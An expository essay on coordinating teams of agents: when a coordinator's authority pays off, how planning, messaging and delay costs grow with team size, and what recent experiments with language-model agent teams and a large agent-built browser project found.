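Authority can be valuable when a team must decide quickly. Suppose a team must choose between two plans and loses two deliveries for every minute it delays. The agents can discuss the plans for six minutes and always find the better one. A coordinator takes one minute but chooses the worse plan a quarter of the time. A coin toss that everyone can see takes no time but chooses the worse plan half the time. The table shows the average number of deliveries lost.

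| Cost of choosing the worse plan | Discussion | Coordinator | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 deliveries | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 deliveries | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 60 deliveries | 12 | 17 | 30 |

The coin is best when the plans are almost equally good, because the team only needs to agree. Discussion is best when the penalty for a mistake is very large. The coordinator is best in between, and that range grows if discussion might take a long time or never end. With a penalty of 60, for example, the coordinator would be best if discussion took nine minutes.

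The coin also shows that a dispute can be settled without a wider view. An agent that knew no more than the others could settle it by naming a plan, if they all followed it. Agents that share an objective usually have good reason to follow, because one that deviates alone is likely to spoil the plan for everybody. For them, "If we disagree, do what agent 1 says" is another joint rule, and agent 1 needs no power to punish anyone. Selfish drivers, by contrast, would need a toll or some form of enforcement.

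An agent may also have private evidence that an order is wrong. If it obeys, the team may carry out a bad plan, but if it disobeys without telling the others, their actions may no longer fit together. Allowing it to object before acting can help, but only if there is time to consider the objection.

Coherence doesn't always require hierarchical control, since the two robots can achieve it with a joint rule. But when agents' choices strongly affect one another, a team can't rely on luck to make those choices fit together. It needs shared rules, learned habits, exchanged plans, a common record or a coordinator.

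A team will often do better with an agent that has the authority to settle a dispute at run time when the existing rules don't cover it, waiting would do more harm than an occasional mistake, and the agent can get the necessary information in time. This authority can be temporary and limited to some decisions. A contract-net manager has it for one task, and TCAS takes precedence over a controller only until the conflict between the aircraft is over.

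## What coordination costs as the team grows

Whether coordination is worth its cost depends partly on the size of the team. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, call coordination scalable if the performance of the whole system improves in proportion to the number of agents, or at least doesn't get worse as agents join. These are very different standards. Suppose each robot can deliver 10 orders an hour, but every pair of robots loses 0.1 orders an hour by keeping in touch. A team of $n$ robots then delivers

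$$10n - 0.1 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

| Robots | Orders per hour | Orders per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.5 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 377.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 505 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 |

This team meets the weaker standard until it has about 100 robots, but it never meets the stronger one. In team theory, as Malone (1986) describes it in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, the designer handles the trade-off by trying to maximise the team's payoff minus the cost of communicating and deciding.

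Coordination creates at least four problems. Someone has to compute a plan, agents have to exchange messages, they may have to wait for decisions, and summaries leave out details needed for a decision. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse.

### Computing a joint plan

Researchers usually study the cost of planning with a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For a team of $m$ agents, it consists of:

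- a finite set of states $S$, with a known starting state
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$
- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_m)$ that the agents' actions in state $s$ lead to state $s'$
- a single reward $R(s, a_1,\dots,a_m)$ for the whole team
- a set of observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent, and the probability $O(o_1,\dots,o_m \mid a_1,\dots,a_m, s')$ of each combination of observations
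- a horizon $T$, the number of steps for which the team acts.

An agent's policy gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far. The agents' policies together form a joint policy, and the problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

Even a tiny team has a huge number of possible joint policies, where a joint policy is one policy for each agent. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and act four times. Each agent first acts before it has observed anything. It then has two possible observation histories at the second step, four at the third and eight at the fourth, which makes 15 situations in all. A policy picks one of the two actions for each situation, so each agent has $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible policies, and the pair has about 1.07 billion joint policies. Adding a fifth step raises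 that to about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Adding a third agent while keeping four steps raises it to about 35 trillion.

A clever method can avoid checking every combination, but it can only help so much. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

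The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle asks whether square tiles of a few types can fill a large grid when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the team version, each of two agents learns the position of one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if both agents have the same square and name different tiles. One corner also needs a particular tile. The agents can guarantee they never lose a point only if they have worked out a valid tiling of the whole grid in advance. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, they learn their positions in 40 steps, but their plan has to cover over a million squares.

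Theorists have proved that some problems in NEXP cannot be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. So no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, but unlike the first conclusion, this depends on an unproved assumption.

These results describe how hard it is to find the best joint rule in the worst case. A designer may settle for less, for example by improving one agent's policy at a time until no change to a single agent's policy would improve the joint rule, which is then called person-by-person optimal. However, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) cites a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best joint rule can be as hard as finding it.

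### How independence and communication help

If the two agents in the tiling problem could tell each other their positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from planning for every combination of observations the agents might separately make. When communication carries no penalty and reveals the full state to everyone, the team can plan like a single agent, in polynomial time. But if messages carry a penalty, the agents also have to plan when to send them, and Goldman and Zilberstein found that the option to communicate doesn't lower the worst-case difficulty of any class of problems they considered.

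Coordination takes less computation when agents are independent. Suppose two rovers are exploring a planet, neither can affect the other's movements or observations, and their observations together reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that each rover then needs to know only its own current state and the time, not its history. If each rover has two actions to choose from at every step, and its own state takes one of two forms after the start, it faces 7 situations over four steps instead of 15, so it has 128 policies instead of 32,768. Over ten steps, it has about 520,000 policies instead of roughly $10^{308}$.

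The rovers lose this independence if, for example, they can push the same boulder from opposite sides. Sharing a goal does not by itself make planning easier.

| Problem | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete (polynomial time) |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete (probably not polynomial) |
| Team, general case | NEXP-complete (certainly not polynomial) |
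| Team with a shared goal state but no independence | NEXP-complete |
| Independent agents that jointly see the full state | NP-complete (probably not polynomial) |
| The same, with one goal state and equal costs for all actions | P-complete |

In the last case, both rovers might have to reach the same lander. Each can plan its own quickest route, because its actions don't change what the other should do. The NP-complete case is harder because the rovers' rewards can still depend on each other, for instance if a second run of the same experiment adds no reward.

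"Polynomial" can also be misleading for a growing team, because running time is measured against the length of the problem's description, which lists every combination of actions. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million combinations in every state, so the problem can still be too large even for a central planner that sees everything.

Dividing the team into groups can reduce the number of combinations a planner must consider. If twelve robots can each take one of ten routes, they have $10^{12}$ combinations. Planning for three groups of four separately leaves 10,000 combinations per group, or 30,000 in all. The resulting plan may be worse because it ignores effects between groups. Horling and Lesser consider hierarchies good at handling scale for this reason, especially when the work divides easily. But the reduction comes from dividing the team, which a designer could do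 in advance.

### Links and messages

If every pair of agents has a direct link, a team of $n$ agents needs $n(n-1)/2$ links. A tree, in which every agent except the top one has a single superior, needs only $n-1$.

| Agents | Links between all pairs | Links in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

If a tree limits how many subordinates each coordinator has, it needs extra agents for its upper levels. If 1,000 workers report to coordinators in groups of ten, the bottom level needs 100 coordinators. Those need ten more above them, and those ten need one at the top, for a total of 111 coordinators in three levels. Ten thousand workers would need 1,111 coordinators in four levels. Coordinators make up about a tenth of the team at either size, so by this measure coordination overhead grows only in proportion to the team.

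The number of links is a poor measure of how much information agents have to read, however. Suppose each of 1,000 agents needs one fact from every other agent. Sending the facts directly takes 999,000 messages. Passing everything up a tree and back down takes only 1,998, but the messages coming down have to contain all the facts, so every agent still reads 999 of them. A tree reduces the reading only if coordinators summarise what they pass on, or if most agents don't need most of the facts.

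Traffic can also pile up at the top. If the 1,000 workers are divided into ten branches of 100 and each worker messages colleagues at random, about 90% of the messages go to another branch and pass through the top coordinator. Direct links between branches can reduce this traffic, and Horling and Lesser mention work that adds such links to a strict hierarchy. A line of neighbours also needs only $n-1$ links and has no top, but errors can build up along it, as they did in the vehicle formations.

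### Waiting for a decision

Coordinators need time to read reports. Suppose 1,000 workers report at the same moment. A coordinator takes one minute to read each report and three minutes to write a summary or, at the top, a decision. The table shows how long the decision takes.

| Reports per coordinator, at most | Coordinators | Levels | Minutes spent reading | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
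| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,003 |
| 32 | 33 | 2 | 64 | 70 |
| 10 | 111 | 3 | 30 | 39 |
| 5 | 251 | 5 | 21 | 36 |
| 2 | 1,001 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Very flat trees are slow because one coordinator has too much to read, and very tall trees are slow because information passes through so many levels. Groups of five give the fastest decision here, three minutes faster than groups of ten, but they need more than twice as many coordinators.

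*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) similarly models managers as information processors with limited capacity. An organisation is efficient in this model if no other arrangement could reduce either the number of managers or the delay without increasing the other. Evenly balanced trees are not efficient, because their upper managers sit idle while the lower ones read, when they could be reading reports themselves.

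For example, suppose the managers need to add up $N$ figures, and adding one figure takes a minute. Let all $P$ managers, including the top one, take an equal share. Once they have finished, half of them hand their totals to the other half, who add them to their own. The remaining managers repeat this until one grand total is left. If the figures divide evenly, the delay is

$$\frac{N}{P} + \lceil \log_2 P \rceil$$

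minutes, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 figures and 100 managers, this comes to $10 + 7 = 17$ minutes. The tree with groups of ten has 111 coordinators and needs 30, even if writing summaries takes no time.

Hiring more managers reduces the delay only up to a point. With 500 managers, the delay is 11 minutes, the minimum, because reading a first figure takes one minute and combining 1,000 figures in pairs takes at least ten one-minute rounds. Doubling the number of figures adds at least another minute. The calculation also assumes that managers can combine partial results in any order without losing information, which is true for a total or a maximum but not for a schedule in which one robot's task depends on another's.

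By the time a large organisation has processed its information, some of it is out of date. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, identify this as a disadvantage of size, which works against advantages such as sharing information and spreading risks. In the tree with groups of ten, a worker's immediate coordinator has read the group's reports after 10 minutes, while the top coordinator needs at least 30. The immediate coordinator can therefore use fresher information for decisions that affect only those ten workers.

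*Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, by Van Zandt, uses a related model and finds that a hierarchy can grow larger when its lower levels make some of the decisions. Its size is still limited, because delay and administrative costs eventually exceed the value of what the top office does. The faster the environment changes, the smaller the best hierarchy is. Both papers' results are about models, and neither establishes where the limit lies for a particular team.

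### Overload, failure and lost detail

Horling and Lesser describe the same tradeoff: flat hierarchies overload their coordinators, and tall ones delay information. They report an experiment by Yadgar and colleagues (2003) that compared hierarchies of different heights on a simulated network with thousands of sensors and targets. Each group of sensors sent data to a local leader, and each level above combined the results into a more abstract picture. Taller hierarchies greatly reduced the computing load on each agent, but shorter ones tracked the targets more accurately because they split the area into fewer pieces and combined the data fewer times.

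Losses compound when summaries are summarized again. If each summary left out a tenth of the important details it received, about 73% would remain after three levels of summary, but only 35% after ten. Real summaries may do better or worse, depending on whether the agents that write them have information about what the decision requires.

An overloaded coordinator can sometimes share its work through *agent cloning*, in which an agent creates a copy of itself and gives the copy some of its tasks. If the copy works under the original, the hierarchy gains a new branch where it is needed. But the copy needs its own computing power, and its results may have to take an extra step to reach their destination, so agents may later merge with their copies or delete them.

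A hierarchy also depends heavily on its top agent. Replacing a failed one may be easy, but Horling and Lesser point out that restoring the information it had gathered can take a lot of work. Adding levels reduces the load on the top agent but creates more places where the chain can break. If each coordinator is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a worker's chain to the top is broken about 3% of the time with three levels of coordinators and almost 10% of the time with ten.

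Most of these breaks affect few workers. If a bottom-level coordinator in the tree of 111 coordinators fails, ten workers lose their link, while a failure at the top leaves all 1,000 without overall direction. The harm depends on what the agents below can do on their own. Delivery robots with daily quotas can probably continue for hours without a strategic layer, but robots that need permission for every trip have to stop.

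### Hierarchies and markets

Markets offer another way to assign tasks in a large team. *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (Malone, 1987) compares two kinds of hierarchy and two kinds of market by three costs. *Production costs* include the capacity needed to do the work and the time tasks spend waiting. *Coordination costs* depend on the links and messages needed to assign tasks. *Vulnerability costs* are the expected losses from an agent's failure until the organisation can adapt.

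The four structures differ in who chooses the tasks and who decides which agent performs them. In the table, each product needs the same type of task, and ten machines can perform it. The message counts cover one task, from assignment to result.

| Structure | Who chooses the tasks | Who assigns them to machines | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | A manager for each product | The same manager, who has a dedicated machine | 2 |
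| Functional hierarchy | One executive for all products | A manager in charge of all ten machines | 4 |
| Centralised market | A manager for each product | A broker | 4 |
| Decentralised market | A manager for each product | The same manager, after inviting bids from all ten machines | 22 |

With $m$ machines, the decentralised market needs $2m+2$ messages for each task: $m$ invitations, $m$ bids, an award and a result. If the number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of machines, the total number of messages grows with the square of $m$.

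The extra messages can still be worthwhile, because they let products share machines. Suppose tasks take an hour on average, arrive at random and vary widely in length, and every machine is busy 80% of the time. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of four hours if each product has its own machine, and about 12 minutes if ten products share ten machines. A functional hierarchy or a broker provides the same benefit with far fewer messages than a decentralised market.

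Centralised markets and functional hierarchies are more vulnerable to failures, however. If the broker fails, no product can get its tasks assigned, and if the executive of a functional hierarchy fails, all work stops. In a decentralised market, a manager whose chosen machine breaks down can award the task to another. A product hierarchy limits the damage to one product but can't move the work elsewhere. In Malone's example, a major breakdown at a factory that makes only Chevrolets stops Chevrolet's production but has no direct effect on the other divisions of General Motors.

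The decentralised market becomes more attractive when communication takes fewer resources, since its main disadvantage is the messages it requires. Experiments have begun to measure whether language-model agents can exchange messages using few resources. Malone's model covers only two ways tasks can affect one another, which are following one another and needing the same machine, so it can't show which structure would best keep robots from colliding. Niman (1992), in a note on *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, proposed a broader measure of vulnerability that includes the opportunities an organisation misses when its structure keeps it from adapting to a change in the market.

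### What comparisons have found

Central control requires more communication and processing as a team grows. Economists have proved, under certain assumptions, that delegating decisions can never beat central control, because a central authority could collect everyone's information and order exactly what the delegates would have done. But the proof ignores the burden of communication and the limits of the authority's processing power.

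Moyaux and McBurney (2008), in *Centralized vs. Market-based and Decentralized Decision-Making*, looked for evidence from experiments, simulations and real organisations. They concluded that central and market-based control are equally efficient on average, but that the results of market-based control vary more. Both conclusions rest mainly on comparisons of socialist and capitalist economies. One study of 65 countries found no significant difference in productivity between the two systems. Another, of 24 European economies, found that the capitalist ones used their resources much more efficiently, which makes the claim of equal averages doubtful. Countries also differ in so many other ways that neither result is much of a guide for a team of robots or programs.

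Moyaux and McBurney found "very little evidence" on which conditions favour which kind of control. They name only three exceptions. One is a decision tree that they say doesn't seem to be based on facts. Another is a mathematical model by Tan and Harker, in which distributed scheduling works well when information technology is cheap compared with production, tasks take a long time and there are not too many agents. The limit on agents is consistent with the message count for decentralised markets. The third is a simulation by Davidsson and colleagues, which also tested mixtures of central and local control.

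The review also shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Clearwater and colleagues tested an auction for cool air in an office building, with an agent bidding for each office. The auction kept temperatures closer to their targets than conventional controllers did. Ygge and Akkermans repeated the comparison in a simulation and found that the auction did better because it combined information from all the offices, while each conventional controller had only its own office's temperature. When they dropped the auction and gave every agent the average temperature and the average target, the system did ten times better than the auction had. Conventional controllers with the same information did equally well. The offices could share this information without a market or a superior.

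### Combining hierarchy with local autonomy

A common recommendation for large teams is to have a hierarchy set the overall direction while local agents make quick decisions themselves. Sun and colleagues call this combination both a practical solution and a promising research direction. They argue that hierarchy provides scale and global coordination while decentralisation provides resilience, and they point to hierarchies in nature and human behaviour. Their argument and examples make the idea plausible but don't test it.

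Davidsson and colleagues' simulation is a very small test, using a supply chain with one agent for production and one for transport. The table shows the total cost when demand forecasts were fairly good and when they were poor, along with the computing time.

| Method | Cost, good forecasts | Cost, poor forecasts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents following local rules | 22.7 | 23.4 | 0.03 |
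| Each agent optimises its own part | 21.7 | 22.7 | 0.07 |
| Central optimiser decides everything | 20.7 | 25.3 | 0.22 |
| Central plan, which the agents use to improve their local decisions | 20.2 | 21.4 | 0.44 |

The central optimiser did well with good forecasts but was the most expensive method with poor ones. The central plan with local decisions was 2% cheaper than the next best method with good forecasts and 6% cheaper with poor ones. However, it took the longest to compute, which might matter much more in a team of a thousand.

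Results from other tests of mixed control vary. In *GLocal*, the hybrid of local repair and central replanning finished soonest once breakdowns became more common. In DESBench's larger factory, teams under the holonic protocol, which let cells refuse jobs, finished far fewer jobs than teams under the stricter hierarchy. None of these tests increased the team from tens of agents to hundreds or thousands. Yadgar and colleagues simulated thousands of sensors, but in a strict hierarchy where agents could communicate only with those directly above and below them.

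The recommendation also leaves open which decisions the local agents should make. In the supply chain and in *GLocal*, they adjusted or repaired a plan that otherwise stayed in force. In the factory, they could refuse jobs, which might then never get done. Three tests are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest it may be safer to let local agents change how they carry out a task than to let them decide whether anyone does it.

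## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents make coordination easier to test, because an experimenter can run the same models on the same tasks and change only how they work together. The results can still be misleading about the effect of a coordinator's authority, because in most of these teams the coordinator also checks the other agents' work and sees more of the problem than they do.

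### One agent compared with four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same prompts and tools throughout. Since its first release in December 2025, the study has grown to 260 combinations of model, task set and design. There were five designs:

- *Single agent*: one agent does everything.
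- *Independent*: several agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Decentralised*: the agents debate in rounds, and each can read all the others.
- *Centralised*: a coordinator divides the work, and the other agents communicate only with it.
- *Hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also send one another a limited number of messages.

The table gives a single agent's success rate on five of the task sets and how much three kinds of team raised or lowered it, as a percentage of that rate.

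| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |

On the financial tasks, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent had to search the news, then company filings, then everything else, and tended to run out of steps before it had covered enough. The coordinator could give each of these searches to a different agent.

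This result is weaker evidence for authority than it looks, because the decentralised teams reached 60.9% with nobody in charge. With about 450 attempts per design, chance could easily produce the 2.2-point gap between them and the teams with a coordinator. Independent agents, which exchanged nothing, achieved about 70% of the coordinator's gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from having several agents search at once.

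Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, where agents must craft objects in a fixed order. The loss ranged from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

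The 9.2% gain for decentralised teams on web search amounts to only 2.9 percentage points. On the sixth task set, which involved running commands on a computer, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent and independent teams did 1.7% better. Each combination in that set covered only 20 tasks, so individual results can be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total budget for reasoning, so each agent in a team got less than a single agent did. Judging by their figures, though, the budget seems not to have covered all the computation the teams used. Averaged over tasks, single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The teams must have used about three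 times as many tokens, perhaps on messages, and that extra computation could explain some of their advantage on the financial tasks.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents. Single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have less than twice their failure rate.

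The figures are estimates of the extra work that arises when coordination fails, based on the tokens in each run's record. Kim and colleagues measure wrong answers separately, dividing the team's failure rate by a single agent's, and put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average, 1.18 times as often as single agents.

Error amplification, the measure behind the 17-fold figure, also had no significant effect of its own on success in the study's statistical model, although it seemed to matter more where single agents were already doing well. Each design has the same value for every task, so the measure's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the designs.

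The study's breakdown of errors says more about what a coordinator contributes. The table shows how often each kind occurred.

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Calculations drifting more than 5% off | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
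| Misread messages or clashing tasks | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Agents that debated as equals made fewer errors than independent ones, achieving most of the reduction seen with a coordinator. In the designs with fewer errors, some agent reads another's work critically before it becomes part of the answer. The independent design deliberately prevented this by not allowing even a vote in its final step. Comparing it with a centralised team therefore varies both checking and authority. A fairer test of authority would add a checker that can reject an answer but can't assign work.

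Hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and peer messages, misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, far more often than other teams. Combining the two methods gave the agents more opportunities to make coordination mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams. In all three model families, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers even beat an all-strong team, 42% to 32%. The test was small and covered only web search, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a team mainly needs a coordinator with good judgement.

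### How far these results reach

Kim and colleagues wanted a formula that predicts how well a team will do. Their best-known version has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in success on data it was not fitted to. A much simpler formula leaves out the measures of coordination and uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. It reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures improve the prediction very little.

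The formula is more useful for choosing between designs. It picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 54% for a formula based on capability alone and 20% for guessing. But those combinations came from the same six task sets used to fit the formula, and it predicted success rates poorly for a task set left out of the fitting.

The most reliable finding is that more agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In a further check, this rule held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and task set. Exceptions include the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and a decentralised team still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues called the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" when they published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable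 language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

The strongest models in the 260 combinations were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since surpassed all three. A further check with other frontier models covered only web search. If the rule holds, teams are worthwhile on fewer of these tasks when the models are stronger. But people also give stronger models harder tasks, on which a single agent may fail often enough to make a team worthwhile again.

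The main experiments used teams of up to four agents, and a smaller trial used up to nine. With a fixed budget, adding agents soon makes each agent's share too small. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. Kim and colleagues saw a hard limit beyond three or four agents.

### A shared store instead of a coordinator

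Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, argue that such limits come largely from how much each agent has to read. If 128 agents each write ten messages of 256 tokens, and every agent reads every message, each has to read about 330,000 tokens. A coordinator that receives every report has the same problem.

Their system, ScaleMAS, has no coordinator and no assigned roles. Agents work at their own pace and share results through a store of messages, using three operations:

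1. An agent *publishes* a piece of finished work, with references to any earlier messages it used. The store rejects a message if a reference doesn't exist, or if the agent doesn't explain what it took from it.
2. An agent *searches* the store in its own words and gets at most eight messages back.
3. An agent *visits* particular messages, for example to check what a result depends on.

The store ranks search results by how well they match the query and by how much other messages have built on them. Each message $m$ has a weight $s_m$, which starts at zero. When a later message cites it, the weight moves 30% of the way towards 1:

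$$s_m \leftarrow s_m + 0.3\,(1-s_m).$$

All weights also shrink by 2% at every step, so a message that agents stop citing loses half its weight in about 34 steps. The ranking adds this weight to a match score, which is 1 for the best match. Suppose the best match has no citations, while another message matches 60% as well and has a weight of 0.51 from two citations it just received. The cited message ranks first because it scores $0.6 + 0.51 = 1.11$, compared with 1 for the uncited message.

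Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS on four kinds of task. Agents had to answer questions by searching web documents, prove theorems in algebra, fix software bugs, and find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, larger groups did better on all four, although performance on bug fixing levelled off after eight agents.

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents |
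|---|---|---|
| Web questions answered | 38.1% | 65.3% |
| Theorems proved | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| Contradictions found | 4.1% | 29.4% |

With the same amount of computation, ScaleMAS did better than AOrchestra on every task. In AOrchestra, a coordinator divides the task and each sub-agent reports back once. ScaleMAS also did better than a debate system in which every agent reads what all the others write. On web questions, the debate system used almost nine times as many tokens with 16 agents as with 2, while its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

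This fits the results of Kim and colleagues better than it may seem to. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, while Qi and colleagues let the total budget grow with the group and then compared systems that had used similar amounts. Debate did badly in large groups in both studies. The new result is that groups can keep improving if agents choose what to read.

With 128 agents, ScaleMAS found 50.9% of the contradictions and was still improving with each doubling of the number of agents. On theorems, it made most of its gains by 16 agents and levelled off just below 60%. The contradiction task is unusually well suited to large groups. Each manual had only 160 passages in this version, so 128 agents could give almost every passage its own reader, and wrong reports carried no penalty. Qi and colleagues did not test independent agents or the coordinator-based system at this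 size, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from sharing.

On the other three tasks, a group passed if any of its agents gave a correct answer. This rule favors bigger groups even if their agents never communicate, because they make more attempts. That may not matter much for theorems, since a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt, but for a web question someone still has to decide which agent's answer to accept.

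A test with four agents separated these effects. In one version, each agent could search only its own messages, and in another, the agents had no store.

| Version | Web questions | Theorems | Bugs fixed | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Private stores | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

Even a private store helped on three of the tasks, presumably because it gave an agent a better memory. Reading one another's work accounted for about half of the total improvement on web questions and somewhat more on theorems and bugs. Sharing information therefore improved results substantially, even though no agent directed the others.

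Performance also depended on how the store ranked messages. When Qi and colleagues ranked them only by how well they matched the query, eight agents answered 40.8% of the web questions instead of 60.0%, no better than when matching messages appeared in random order. Citations from other agents worked as a loose check, since messages that named a document with real evidence received about twice as many citations as those that named other documents.

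The group can still converge on a mistake. In one example, agents had to identify who wrote a set of papers. In groups of two and four, every agent gave the same wrong name. In a group of eight, one agent found the right name, others built on its message, and four agents that had the wrong name each switched after a single search.

ScaleMAS also performed well when agents failed. Seven healthy agents and one that returned only errors found 19.4% of the contradictions, the same as seven healthy agents alone. When every agent, including the coordinator, randomly missed a fifth of its steps, the coordinator-based system's score fell by more than half. That system is only one design, and a hierarchy that can replace its coordinator might do better.

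### When agents agree too soon

Sharing can also push a group towards one idea before it has considered others. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call this an "idea basin". They propose a field called Agent Management Science, which borrows from research on how people organise work. They used it to design a system for proving mathematical results.

One experiment tested GPT-6.1 Sol agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a research-level problem set. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation solved 78%. In the phased organisation, agents explore alternatives instead of settling into one line of reasoning, and a team checks each promising answer.

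With 23 problems, these percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solved. The phased organisation solved five more problems than the team of four, which is encouraging, but the gap could shrink in a larger test. The two systems also differ in more than one way, so the gain could come from the wider search, the checking or the extra computation. Neither the search nor the checking requires an agent that can overrule the others, because a designer can set the order of the phases in advance.

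Lattimer and colleagues also had the same ten agents work either as one group or as several separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, and the difference was as large as 13 percentage points.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each group commits to one idea, which has a 30% chance of being right. If ten agents together can carry out a right idea 90% of the time, they succeed with probability 0.27. If five agents can do it 60% of the time, each group of five succeeds with probability 0.18, and at least one of two groups with independent ideas succeeds with probability $1-(1-0.18)^2$, or about 0.33. On a more laborious task, where five agents manage it only 30% of the time and ten still manage it 90% of the time, the probability for the two groups falls to about 0.17, and the single group does better.

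### Building a browser and a compiler

Companies have also published reports on much larger teams working on real projects. Each report covers a single case without a comparison group, and the companies sell the tools or models involved. But the reports describe failures in detail, which the controlled studies seldom do.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes software for programming with AI, began with agents of equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from taking the same task. But agents held locks for too long, failed to release them or changed the file without one, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

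Cursor then dropped the locks and let any agent write to the file, as long as the file hadn't changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

The next version, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task and finished it without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Hundreds of agents organised this way spent about a week writing a web browser with more than a million lines of code.

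This is the strongest evidence for authority among the field reports, because the agents of equal rank already had a shared record and still neglected the hard work. The planners turned the project into tasks that some worker had to finish. But Cursor also changed other things. Fresh starts helped against agents that drifted or fixated on one approach, and Lin considers the wording of the prompts more important than the models or the software around them.

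Cursor's experience gives less support to central checking. Cursor added an "integrator" to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The workers could already resolve such conflicts themselves.

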